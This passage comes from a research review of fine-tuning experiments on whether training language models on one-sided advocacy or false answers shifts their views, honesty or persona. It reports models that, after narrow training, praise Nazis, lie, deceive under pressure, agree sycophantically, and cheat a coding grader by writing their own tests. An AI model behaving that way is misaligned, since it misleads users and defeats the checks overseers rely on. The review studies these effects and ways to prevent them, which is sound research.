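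On criminal justice, the original model scored about 0.65, somewhat left of the midpoint. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers changed the score by −0.32, to about 0.33. To measure amplification, Graham and colleagues subtracted the +0.11 shift produced by the five examples from the −0.31 shift produced by fine-tuning, which gives −0.42. The formula has no control model, but the balanced copy can serve as one because it was trained on the same questions in the same academic style. Its score changed by −0.11. Subtracting its shift gives a drift of −0.21 from the right-leaning answers and +0.31 from the left-leaning ones.

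| Subject | Original score | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 0.65 | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | 0.63 | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Education | 0.59 | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| History before 1900 | 0.59 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | 0.58 | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Science and technology | 0.56 | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
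| Non-Western politics | 0.55 | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Moral questions | 0.55 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Relationships | 0.55 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | 0.54 | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Hobbies and practical skills (control) | 0.51 | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Judges from three other model families gave almost the same pattern. But each column comes from a single training run, so the results don't show how much the shifts would vary across runs. Rewriting the answers in a friendlier chatbot style reduced the average shifts from about 0.20 in each direction to −0.13 and +0.16.

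Opinions on separate topics may change together because they depend on some of the same parts of the network. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified a group of neurons, about 4% of the total, whose activity differed between models trained on left-leaning and right-leaning content on all six topics studied. Freezing these neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread of opinion changes to other topics by about 20%, so most of the spread must have another cause.

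### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also used two sets of 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing and left-wing views. Scores range from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning training | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning training | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced training | 0.28 | 0.22 |

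The right-trained model also became more extreme on the left-wing prompts, which a simple move to the right would not explain. Some of these prompts ask for a persuasive essay or the strongest case for a position, such as violent revolution. The scores therefore partly measure how readily a model argues a side on request, which it can do without holding the view. Opinions a model gives when it isn't asked to argue a side are better evidence of drift. When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-trained model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences instead of discrimination.

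### Prompting, another model and diluted data

On new economics questions, five examples in the prompt had most of the effect of fine-tuning (−0.21 compared with −0.26 for the right-leaning answers). On other subjects, the right-leaning examples had almost no effect on average, while fine-tuning shifted answers by about −0.20. The left-leaning examples shifted them by about +0.15, close to the +0.20 from fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues suggest using a few examples to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. On criminal justice, however, the right-leaning examples moved answers left and fine-tuning moved them right, so a developer using this preview would have predicted the wrong direction.

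The effect was weaker in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. Right-leaning training shifted it by −0.04 on average and left-leaning training by +0.09. Training on balanced answers shifted it by −0.06, more than right-leaning training did.

Graham and colleagues then retrained GPT-4.1 with one ordinary question, such as a coding request, for every economics question. This halved the average left-leaning shift to +0.10, though it remained clear on all ten subjects. The right-leaning shift almost disappeared, at −0.02, and remained clear only on the environment and science. The original model already leaned left, and the ordinary examples may have helped to move it back toward that position. Arnesen and colleagues also mixed instruction-following examples into their debate training, but these results suggest that such mixing doesn't reliably prevent drift.

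### What the balanced answers did

The balanced copy is the closest available test of whether presenting both sides prevents drift. Its average shift was −0.05, compared with 0.20 in either direction for the slanted copies, so balance prevented most of the drift. In the chatbot style, the shift was only −0.02.

Graham and colleagues take the remaining shift as a sign that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications. The table suggests instead that the training weakened the model's existing lean. The balanced copy moved towards the midpoint on all ten subjects, and moved furthest where the original model leaned most. Adding the shifts to the original scores gives values between 0.51 and 0.54 on every subject, so the training removed about two-thirds of the original lean. A general push to the right should also have moved the everyday subjects that started near 0.50, such as technology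 habits, but those hardly changed. On a large set of survey questions, the balanced copy's answers moved closer to those of both Republicans and Democrats.

One result doesn't fit, because Gemma moved further from the midpoint after balanced training. When it had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, it picked the left one 39% of the time before the training and 32% after. The order of the options may have contributed, because the question bank always listed the right-leaning one first.

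If the midpoint explanation is correct, the model learned to present both sides even on subjects its training never mentioned. That is still a change in its stated views. For example, its answer on congestion charges might change from "the evidence favours them" to "the evidence is mixed", which would be less accurate if the first answer was right. Presenting both sides could also explain some of the balanced copy's extremity score, because the scoring guide penalises giving "both sides" of a bigoted claim.

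### Balanced answers and alternating sides

A balanced answer weighs the cases for and against in one text, which a debater presenting one case at a time never has to do. Suppose one model is trained on 200 balanced answers about congestion charges, and another on 100 answers in favour and 100 against, with no role prompts. Both sets average to the midpoint, but the first model learns to compare the two cases, while the second learns to give one-sided answers that are about equally likely to support or oppose the charges. The two models could have the same average score, so a researcher would also have to look at how widely individual answers vary.

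Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) come closer to the second case in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of responses written from progressive and conservative viewpoints. Before and after training, they gave the model pairs of opposite political requests, and a judge model decided whether it had treated the two sides consistently. Although the training data included both slants, the share of pairs treated consistently fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. When the training prompts correctly labelled the slant of each response and the test prompt asked for an unbiased response, the share was 64.8%. Randomly shuffled labels made no difference.

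This still differs considerably from debate training. The response writers deliberately helped their own side well and the other side badly, whereas a debater tries to argue both sides well. The test also measures how well the model helps each side, without eliciting its opinion. A model could fail it by being inconsistent, without favoring either side overall.

### A changed opinion or a noisier one

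If training makes a model's answers more erratic, the result can look like a change in its views. For example, a model that always rated its support for congestion charges at 9 on a scale from 0 to 9 would average 8.1 if training made it answer at random one time in five, even though its other answers stayed the same.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just under 100 examples that asked for its favourite sports team and answered with a team's name. One version learned to prefer teams from the American South, and another learned to prefer teams from coastal states. Terry then asked the models for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions and recorded the probability of each number.

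The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The trained models spread theirs more widely. Ratings of support for gay marriage, which had almost certainly been 9 before training, were now occasionally 1. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a rating of 1, it sometimes defended the rating and sometimes said it had meant 9. In one explanation it wrote that "Marriage equality is a basic human right". Terry suggests that the wider spread may largely reflect a loss of coherence. But random answers can't explain everything, since both trained models often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original had given a neutral 5.

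Comparing two models trained on opposite sides helps to isolate a coherent shift. Noise, or a greater willingness to express opinions, should affect both models in roughly the same way and mostly cancel in the difference between their scores. Terry's two models gave similar answers to most questions, so that difference is small. On criminal justice, the left- and right-trained economics models differ by 0.52.

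The trivial subject alone does not explain Terry's result. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music, with country for the right and hip-hop for the left, and its views on criminal justice moved by −0.30 and +0.20 respectively. Those answers covered many questions and often gave reasons, so they may have suggested a particular kind of person more strongly than a team's name did. The two experiments also used different models.

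A coherent shift in views can come with noisier answers. When the right-trained economics model had to choose between two options, swapping their order changed its usual choice on 40% of items, compared with 18% for the original model. Forced choices can also show a lean that disappears when the model is free to qualify its answer, as *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes.

### Transfer to assigned sides

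Claude wrote the slanted economics answers to fit a description of a viewpoint, much as debaters write speeches to fit an assigned side. But GPT-4.1 learned them as the assistant's own replies to ordinary questions. This corresponds to training with $s = 0$ in the earlier worked example. The model has no role to respond to, so training changes only $b$, its own view.

These experiments therefore estimate what training on one-sided advocacy might do without role labels. A developer could omit the labels by accident, for instance by removing the role instructions from debate transcripts before fine-tuning on them. The model's views could drift much less with the labels in place, but none of these experiments trained a model on the same speeches with and without a debate role. They also used imitation or preference optimisation, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

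## Experiments that train models to assert what they disbelieve

Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers that were slanted but factually defensible, so the model did not have to contradict anything it treated as true. Debate training can require a model to do so. Arnesen and colleagues assigned half their debaters the wrong answer to a question about a story, which a capable model will often recognise as wrong. Other researchers have trained models on false or harmful answers outside debates and found that the damage can spread far beyond the training topic.

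### Insecure code and the teaching-material control

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant always replied with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for, and never warned them about it. The trained model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. How often it happens depends on the questions asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

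Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but gave the user a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a course on secure coding. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. They suggest that a legitimate reason accounts for the insecure code, so the model can learn to write it without learning to be malicious.

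A role prompt similarly gives a debater a reason for what it says. If the control result also holds for debate, training on speeches with role prompts should do much less harm than training on the same speeches without them.

Later work found that the control data can also produce some misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the questions were worded as requests for class materials. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3% with the classroom wording.

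The framing also matters when the model's weights stay the same. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that put eight examples of harmful financial advice into a model's prompt. When the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies, 32.4% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same text appeared as documents.

Training on insecure code does not always produce emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task, and in five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of the skill. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties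 of the training data.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to cause broad misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) matched harmful datasets with controls that had the same prompts and format but harmless answers, and the 104 control runs produced almost no misalignment on average. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), training on wrong answers in any of several narrow subjects caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers also caused broad misalignment.

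### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A likely explanation is that models learn to represent different kinds of speaker from their original training text, and training on bad answers in one subject pushes them towards imitating a speaker who is bad in general. OpenAI found a feature inside GPT-4o that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity rose more after training on wrong answers than on right ones. Strengthening the feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

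Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

1. **Finding the directions.** The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The words were identical, so any difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and summarised each subject's differences as four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. On average, the directions for any two subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.
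2. **Removal.** Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. If the columns of $U$ are the directions, removal replaces the activations $h$ with $h - UU^{\top}h$. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%.
3. **Injection.** Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. A random direction of the same strength produced none.

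The directions existed before any harmful training, which supports the view that fine-tuning draws on a type of speaker the model already represents. But removing them during training also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the removal may have kept the model from playing any bad character. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. All the results come from one model.

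Nadaf's results on the teaching control are mixed. The first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more strongly on insecure code than on the same code with a teaching request. After full training, the expected difference did not appear, with misaligned answer rates of 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the teaching version. The control may therefore protect some models and not others.

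The explanation suggests that the harm from training a model to debate depends on what kind of speaker the training speeches imply. Defending a guilty client doesn't make a barrister a liar, because everyone knows that barristers argue the cases they are given. A model trained only on the barrister's speeches would not have that information.

### Five levels of wrongness

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on false but harmless answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. This is closer to the debater's situation than training on insecure code or reckless financial advice, which can hurt people, because a wrong answer about a short story is usually harmless too.

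The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the model to answer each question incorrectly, then prompted it three more times to make its previous answer even more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the lowest-level answer was Madrid, the middle-level answer was London, and the highest-level answer was "floating in the Gulf of Mexico". The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on the answers at each level and trained controls on correct answers.

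They then asked each copy Betley and colleagues' questions. In mathematics, 4% of answers were misaligned after training on the mildest errors and more than 60% after training on the worst. They measured prior disbelief by the probability that the model, before this training, gave to an answer of each level when the correct answer was also an option. The less probable the training answers, the more misaligned the model became. The correlation was above 0.8 in all four subjects, and above 0.7 on a second set of questions from work at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a smaller Qwen model and with Google's Gemma-4-31B. The main model kept most of its general knowledge, so general damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the misaligned answers.

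This experiment can't separate the effect of disbelief from the effect of absurdity. Placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid could be an honest mistake, but placing it in the Gulf of Mexico looks deliberate. The model disbelieves the worst answers more strongly than the mildest ones, but the worst answers also look more deliberately wrong, which could by itself shift the model towards imitating a dishonest speaker. Debate speeches are usually closer to the mildest answers, because a speech has to be plausible to win.

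Internal measurements also showed a shift towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism on neutral questions, which grew with the wrongness of the training answers.

### One false fact at a time

In a second set of experiments, each model learned a single falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the untrained model clearly represented as true. The false version of the Brexit fact was that Remain won the 2016 referendum and Britain never left the European Union. They collected answers to 120 questions per fact, from school newsletters about the referendum to plans for a weekend in Paris.

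The false answers came from two kinds of prompt. For the "instructed-false" answers, a system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly on the basis of the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive-false" answers, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. A third set of answers gave the true version as a control.

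After training, every model stated its false fact. To find out what it still represented as true, they applied a probe to matched true and false statements and calculated

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar{t} - \bar{f}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{t}$ and $\bar{f}$ are the average probe scores for the true and false versions and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores on unrelated statements. A large value means that the truth still outranks the falsehood inside the model, and a value below zero means that the falsehood has taken over.

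Among models trained on instructed-false answers, those that kept more of their original belief were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the second set. The first figure appears to leave out Pluto, whose model was more misaligned than its remaining belief predicted. Both estimates are rough because they rest on a dozen facts, and the true value of the second could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The facts also differ in how famous they are. A falsehood about the largest ocean is more blatant than one about a Nobel prize, and probably harder to make a model accept.

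Comparing the two kinds of false answer avoids this problem because both concern the same fact. The immersive version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. For the other, about mitochondria, it did better on the first set of questions and tied on the second. After immersive training, most models also ranked the falsehood above the truth. So a model that comes to accept a false claim seems to become less broadly misaligned than one that only learns to assert it.

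Surviving belief can't be the whole explanation, since immersive training caused less misalignment even at the same level of surviving belief. The two experiments also conflict on whether more misaligned models seem closer to accepting their falsehoods. In the first they did, because the probe was worse at distinguishing the training answers from the truth as those answers became more wrong. In the second they seemed further from accepting them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues explain both results as inconsistency between a model's answers and different internal measurements. This explanation may be right, but it doesn't yet provide a single measurement that predicts misalignment in both experiments.

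Screening the training text for harmful content would not have caught the problem. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, compared with more than 75% of a dataset of bad medical advice. A similar filter would probably flag just as few debate speeches.

### Adopting a claim or only asserting it

These results suggest that training a model to argue against its beliefs could change it in two ways. Suppose a model believes that a city's congestion charge reduced traffic, and training repeatedly makes it argue that traffic did not fall. The model could come to believe that traffic did not fall, or it could keep its original belief and become more willing to say things it does not believe.

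| | The model adopts the claim | The model becomes readier to assert falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Internal measurements | Traffic did not fall | Traffic fell |
| Answer to a commuter's plain question | Traffic did not fall | Traffic fell |
| Press statement for a campaign against the charge | Traffic did not fall | Traffic did not fall |
| Drift in a survey of its views | Large | None |

In a survey, the questions are plain and the model has nothing to gain from a false answer. A survey detects the first change but can miss the second, which appears only when someone gives the model a reason to say something else. Even when a survey detects a change, it may not show which kind. For example, all the single-fact models gave the false answer to ordinary questions about their fact, whether or not the probe still ranked the truth higher.

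To detect the second change, a researcher has to compare a model's plain answer with what it says under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this by first eliciting the model's belief $b$ and then putting the model in a situation that rewards contradicting it. The quantity of interest is

$$P\left(M(x_{\text{pressure}}) \neq b \;\middle|\; M(x) = b\right)$$

where $M(x)$ is the answer to the plain question and $M(x_{\text{pressure}})$ the answer in the pressured situation. A model can be wrong about traffic and still score as honest, as long as it says the same thing in both.

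Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this benchmark after training it on correct or incorrect answers. On the part that asks the model to provide facts, its honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after incorrect mathematics. For medical answers, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On the part about disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on incorrect mathematics did not lower it. Results were weaker on a second benchmark, where the model trained on the worst insecure code was deceptive in 26.8% of cases, compared with 26.9% for the original model. This is reasonable evidence that training on falsehoods can make a model more likely to contradict itself, though not in every setting.

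A prompt can make a model defend claims it disbelieves, without any training. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a Qwen model's reported commitment to defending false answers rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its own estimate of the chance that they were true stayed below 0.08. A debater needs this skill, but training could make a model use it when nobody has asked it to argue a side.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, test more fully whether a model has adopted a claim. They check whether it uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and has activations resembling those for true statements. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with ordinary web text. For the related tasks, they would ask a model trained on the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F to program a smart oven, for instance, or to estimate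 a bakery's maintenance budget.

Plausible falsehoods often passed all three tests, but blatant ones were fragile. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. Prompts alone could make a model use a false claim, but the model usually abandoned the claim when challenged. If advocacy training works similarly, repeated speeches for a plausible claim would be more likely to change the model's belief, while speeches for an obvious falsehood would be more likely to make it say things it does not believe. However, debate speeches differ from encyclopaedia articles, and a model trained on strong speeches for both sides may be less likely to adopt either view.

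### The missing instruction

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed the system prompts before training, so the model was trained on both kinds of false answer as ordinary replies to ordinary questions. The names "instructed" and "immersive" describe only how the researchers produced the answers. The comparison shows that the content of the answers matters, but it does not show what happens when the training examples include an instruction to answer falsely.

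A debater can normally see a role prompt. The teaching-material control suggests that this prompt would reduce the damage, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test that, and they leave inoculation prompting to future work. Their results apply more directly when a developer strips the role prompts from debate transcripts, or when a critic is prompted to be honest but rewarded for false objections.

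### Questions without a firm belief

Disbelief can affect the outcome of training only if the model already disbelieves the claim it is trained to assert. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues dropped 8 of their 20 facts because the untrained model did not represent the true version as true, so their experiments don't cover cases where the model lacks a belief to contradict. A model may have no firm view on many contested questions.

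In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked nine models about 24 political issues. They reworded the questions, added arguments and translated the prompts into other languages. The model's stance stayed the same under all these changes in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. Five models gave an opposite answer to at least one rewording of the direct question of whether children should make the main decisions about their own lives, but none did when asked whether women should have the same rights as men. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found more stability, with answers to at least four of five multiple-choice prompts agreeing in 73% of cases, and cautions that disagreement between different methods doesn't necessarily mean the underlying stance is unstable.

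Whether cities should charge drivers is partly a question of values, and a model can argue either side well without stating anything it represents as false. The first risk, that a weakly held view moves towards the side the model argues most often, is therefore more likely here. The second risk applies when a speech contains invented evidence, because a model that makes up a traffic study is asserting a falsehood even if the opinion it supports is reasonable.

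Whether a belief survives training is also harder to measure for opinions than for facts. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain true and false statements, and they warn that it may capture a different property when applied to plausible falsehoods. A statement such as "congestion charges are fair" is even further from the probe's training data, so the probe's score may be a poor measure of whether the model accepts it.

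If disbelief drives the damage, the same factual debates could do more harm to a stronger model, unless its role prompt prevents it. Arnesen and colleagues' small model sometimes preferred the wrong answer when it could choose, so being assigned a wrong answer didn't always conflict with its own judgement. A stronger model would recognise more of those answers as wrong, so it would more often have to argue for something it disbelieved.

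## Whether a role prompt keeps learning inside the role

A role prompt protects a model's ordinary answers from debate training only if the model learns to limit the new behaviour to that prompt. OpenAI applied one reward only under a particular system prompt, but the behaviour it encouraged also appeared in conversations without that prompt.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users could once choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt describing the model as a playful, nerdy mentor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward used to train models to adopt this personality happened to favour mentions of goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, replies with these words tended to score higher than other replies to the same problem.

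After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of mentions of the word. Mentions per reply were about 78 times as frequent under the Nerdy prompt as in the rest of ChatGPT, but a third of all mentions were in replies to users who had not chosen that personality.

OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Equal proportional increases can differ greatly in absolute size, since doubling takes a rate of 10% to 20% but a rate of 0.1% only to 0.2%. In terms of the earlier worked example, training mostly changed $b$, the model's own tendency, and hardly changed $w$, its response to the role.

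The habit also spread through reused text. Developers often fine-tune later models on replies that earlier ones wrote, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex. A company that reused winning debate speeches as ordinary training examples would similarly risk spreading habits learned in the debater role.

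The goblin case is better evidence about habits that help on both sides of a debate, such as overstatement, than about opinions. A goblin metaphor fits into almost any reply, while a view on congestion charges matters only when the subject comes up. The reward always favoured goblins, whereas balanced debates push an opinion in both directions. A debater's prompt also specifies the side to argue, while the published part of the Nerdy prompt contains no mention of goblins.

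### Distance from the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why only some behaviours spread beyond their training prompt. They propose that a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. In their account, if a training prompt evokes a character close to the default, training changes the shared persona and the behaviour spreads. If the character is more distant, training mostly changes that character.

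Training a model without a system prompt can also change how it behaves when given one. In a small experiment, Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned with no system prompt to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When a system prompt then told the model to refuse harmful requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them.

For the main test, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, agreeing with users about maths answers, cheating on coding tests and keeping reasoning short. They trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 models in all, and measured how narrowly each behaviour generalised:

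$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{off}}|}\sum_{s_o \in S_{\text{off}}} B(s_o; s_{\text{tr}})$$

Here $B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$ is how often a model trained under prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$ shows the behaviour under prompt $s$, and $S_{\text{off}}$ is the set of other test prompts that don't request the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of replies under its training prompt and in 10% on average under the others, its narrowness is 50 percentage points.

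Zhao and colleagues measured each prompt's distance from the default before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through the original model, once with the prompt and once without a system prompt, and compared its average activations. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts stayed narrower. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance explains roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. They recommend using distance only to rank prompts, not to predict how far a behaviour will spread.

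They also tried to locate the behaviour inside the trained models by replacing some of their activations with the original model's. In models that generalised narrowly, replacing activations at the system prompt removed more of the behaviour. In models that generalised broadly, replacing them at the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation, removed more.

Including the same prompt in every training example doesn't guarantee that the model will show the trained behaviour only under that prompt. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama on risky financial advice under a system prompt that stated only a session number. On general questions, 57.1% of its answers were misaligned with that number in the prompt, and 48.8% were misaligned with other prompts. When the training prompt instead described the model as a homunculus, an artificial being made by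 alchemy, the figures were 67.0% and 27.7%.

### Changing how far a behaviour spreads

Prompts far from the default may differ in other ways too, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. In one set of experiments, they trained a model on one behaviour with no system prompt and then on another under a specific prompt. When the model had first learned to mention goblins, the narrowness of the flattery it learned later was 7.4 points instead of 20.7. The specific prompts had also moved closer to the default.

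Training under the specific prompt affected answers under other prompts more when both stages taught the model to mention goblins. Training only under the specific prompt left goblin mentions under other prompts at 0.4%. An earlier stage with no system prompt brought them to 46.4%, and training under the specific prompt then raised them to 68.0%.

In another set of experiments, they trained a model under a system prompt to reproduce the replies it would give to web texts without one. One of the prompts they used was the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt. With this training, that sentence's distance from the default fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. The narrowness of the cheating that the model later learned under it fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the model cheated about as often under other prompts as under the one it was trained with. The narrowness of goblin mentions fell only from 61.9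 to 51.3.

The figure of 61.9 seems to conflict with what happened at OpenAI, since a habit learned under part of the same prompt mostly stayed confined to it. This may be partly because OpenAI compared relative increases, while Zhao and colleagues compared percentage points. The training also differed, as the small models imitated replies that always mentioned a goblin and OpenAI's models learned through reinforcement learning.

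### A penalty for changing the default

If the shared persona spreads unwanted behaviour, a developer can try to hold it still during training. Zhao and colleagues do this with persona-preserving regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(f_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\right)\right]$$

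The first term trains the model $f_\theta$ on the task with the training prompt. The second measures how much the model's replies to other inputs $x$, with no system prompt ($s_\emptyset$), differ from those of the frozen starting model $f_0$.

Without the penalty, a Qwen model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With the penalty, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%. Cheating in Llama was harder to contain. Under other prompts, the penalty reduced it from 87.1% to 24.5%. Mixing in replies that the starting model had written with no system prompt worked about as well as the penalty.

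A version for reinforcement learning had a larger effect. Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems with a grader it could exploit by writing its own test function. After standard training, it cheated in 42% to 55% of answers under four test prompts, one of which told it not to cheat. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% of answers and was about as accurate as after standard training. A conventional penalty, applied under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but lost most of the gain in accuracy.

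The cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, so here the penalty kept the model from learning to cheat, rather than confining the cheating to a role. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty gave the model fewer chances to try the exploit and be rewarded for it. It could similarly make a debater slower to discover effective arguments if they are unlike anything the original assistant would write. But if the inputs $x$ included contested questions, such as whether cities should charge drivers, the penalty would also directly discourage changes in the model's stated views on them.

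### What this implies for a debater's prompt

Applying Zhao and colleagues' results to debate is an inference, because they did not test a debater's prompt or train any model on opinions. Their closest prompt has the model play a competitive person who is "energized by contests and the pursuit of victory". When a model learned to cheat under this prompt, the narrowness was 34.6 points, compared with 18.5 under the playful mentor prompt. If a debater's prompt is at least as far from the default as the competitive one, it should confine what the model learns better than a prompt for a friendly assistant would.

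A polite request for the best case against congestion charges would probably be less effective than a role prompt at keeping the learning from spreading to other answers, because a helpful assistant answers such requests all the time. Training a model to write the strongest case for a view could therefore affect its ordinary answers more than training it to act as a prosecutor, even if the arguments were the same.

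The order of training could matter too. A company might train a model first on persuasive essays without role prompts, then on debates with role prompts. By analogy with the two-stage experiments, the essays could make what the model learns from the debates spread further outside the role.

All these experiments used a fixed system prompt. In a real debate, the assigned side may appear in a user's message, and the role may become clear only over several turns. Zhao and colleagues say it is an open question whether distance matters in the same way in such debates.

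### Asking for the unwanted trait

The meaning of a prompt can also limit what a model learns, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate it with a simple experiment:

1. They took a set of maths questions and had half the answers written in Spanish and half in French.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers. On unrelated requests, it then replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%.
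3. They fine-tuned another copy on the same answers, but placed the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each Spanish example.
4. They tested this copy without the instruction. It never replied in Spanish.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so there is less need for training to change the model's behaviour in general. Their finding that prompts worked only if they described the trait supports this. A prompt that closely resembled an effective one but left out the unwanted behaviour had no effect. They also tested prompts that relied on an invented association, such as a character called Bob speaking Spanish. These prompts worked only after the researchers had taught the model the association.

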